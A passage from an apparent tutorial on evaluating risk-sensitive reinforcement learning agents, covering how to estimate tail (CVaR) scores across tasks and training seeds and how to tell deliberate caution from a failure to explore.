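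If the designer runs only one trial per task, the tail score also reflects luck within each task. Suppose every task has an expected return of 100, and returns within each task have a standard deviation of 20 due to luck. The task-level CVaR is 100, but a test with one trial per task would give about 58.7 at $\alpha = 0.05$. This estimate is correct for the total-return objective but too low for the task-level objective.

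Greenberg and colleagues' method of averaging several separate trials per task helps here too, raising the score to 89.7 with 16 trials per task. The designer can also use half the trials to find the worst tasks and the other half to score them, which gives 100 in this example. When tasks do differ, this split score tends to be too high, because some of the worst tasks do well by chance in the first half and aren't selected. With many test tasks, the true value therefore usually lies between the two scores.

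More test tasks do not reduce the differences between training runs. Suppose the tail score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 6. Five trained agents, each tested on a separate set of 1,000 tasks, give an average tail score with a standard error of 2.8. Testing each on 10,000 tasks lowers this only to 2.7, while training 20 agents lowers it to 1.4. The designer should compute CVaR for each agent before averaging. If all the returns were pooled, the worst ones could all come from one failed run, and the result would be a poor measure of an agent from a successful run.

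Tasks outside the training range need a separate score. If the agent trained with body masses from half to double the standard value, tests at 2.5 and 3 times that value show how quickly performance falls. The training distribution gives these tasks no probability, so a CVaR over them depends on the mix the designer chose. Reporting a result for each mass is clearer. A low score may only mean that the task is hard, and training a second agent on the new masses helps show whether it is.

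### Caution or failure to explore

An agent that doesn't explore may be right not to. To check, the designer can lower the penalty for gathering information and see whether the agent starts to gather it. In example B, an agent that maximises its mean return should take the test at a penalty of up to 6, and one with the task-level tail objective at $\alpha = 0.3$ should take it at up to 10. If an agent trained for the mean skips the test at 7, it may be acting correctly. If it still skips the test at 3, it has not learned to explore. The penalty at which an agent switches also shows how cautious it is.

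In example A, information is worth nothing to an agent with $\alpha = 0.7$, so at any price the agent can behave like one that never learned to explore. Lowering the price is therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

The designer therefore has to make the information useful in the bad task. For example, a third action could give a reward of 2 per step in the bad task but −100 in the good one. Over ten steps, trying the risky action once and then choosing the best action returns 17 in the bad task and 30 in the good one, compared with 10 for always playing safe. A cautious agent should now explore, so if the agent still plays safe, caution does not explain its behaviour.

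A trained policy cannot respond to payoffs that were absent from its training. The designer should either vary the payoffs during training and include them in the policy's input, or train a new agent on the changed problem with the same settings. If the new agent explores, the training method can find exploration when it improves returns, so caution is the more likely reason that the original agent did not explore. The designer should use several seeds because one run may fail by chance.

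Another test is to force the agent to take the informative action once. In example C, the designer can send the agent to the new site in the first episode and count how often it returns after finding 10. An agent that returns can use information but does not seek it. One that doesn't return also fails to use the information, which an exploration bonus during training might fix. The result should be interpreted carefully for an agent like the one that always walked around the abyss. That agent may be right to avoid the bridge and still not know what to do there, because it stopped practising.

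An agent can be cautious because it dislikes risk or because it dislikes unknown probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) separates these causes with choices between boxes of marbles. One box always pays 0, and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them, while a risk-averse agent takes the sure 0. If the second box's payoffs are hidden, an agent that is neutral towards known risks but dislikes unknown probabilities also avoids that box. Once the payoffs are revealed, this agent becomes indifferent, but the risk-averse agent still takes the sure 0.

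A designer can run a similar test on a belief-conditioned policy by giving it a belief that assigns all probability to the true task. If the agent then takes actions it had avoided, it was avoiding them because it was uncertain about the task. If it still avoids them although they have a higher expected return, it may be avoiding risk from randomness within the task, or it may never have learned what those actions are worth.
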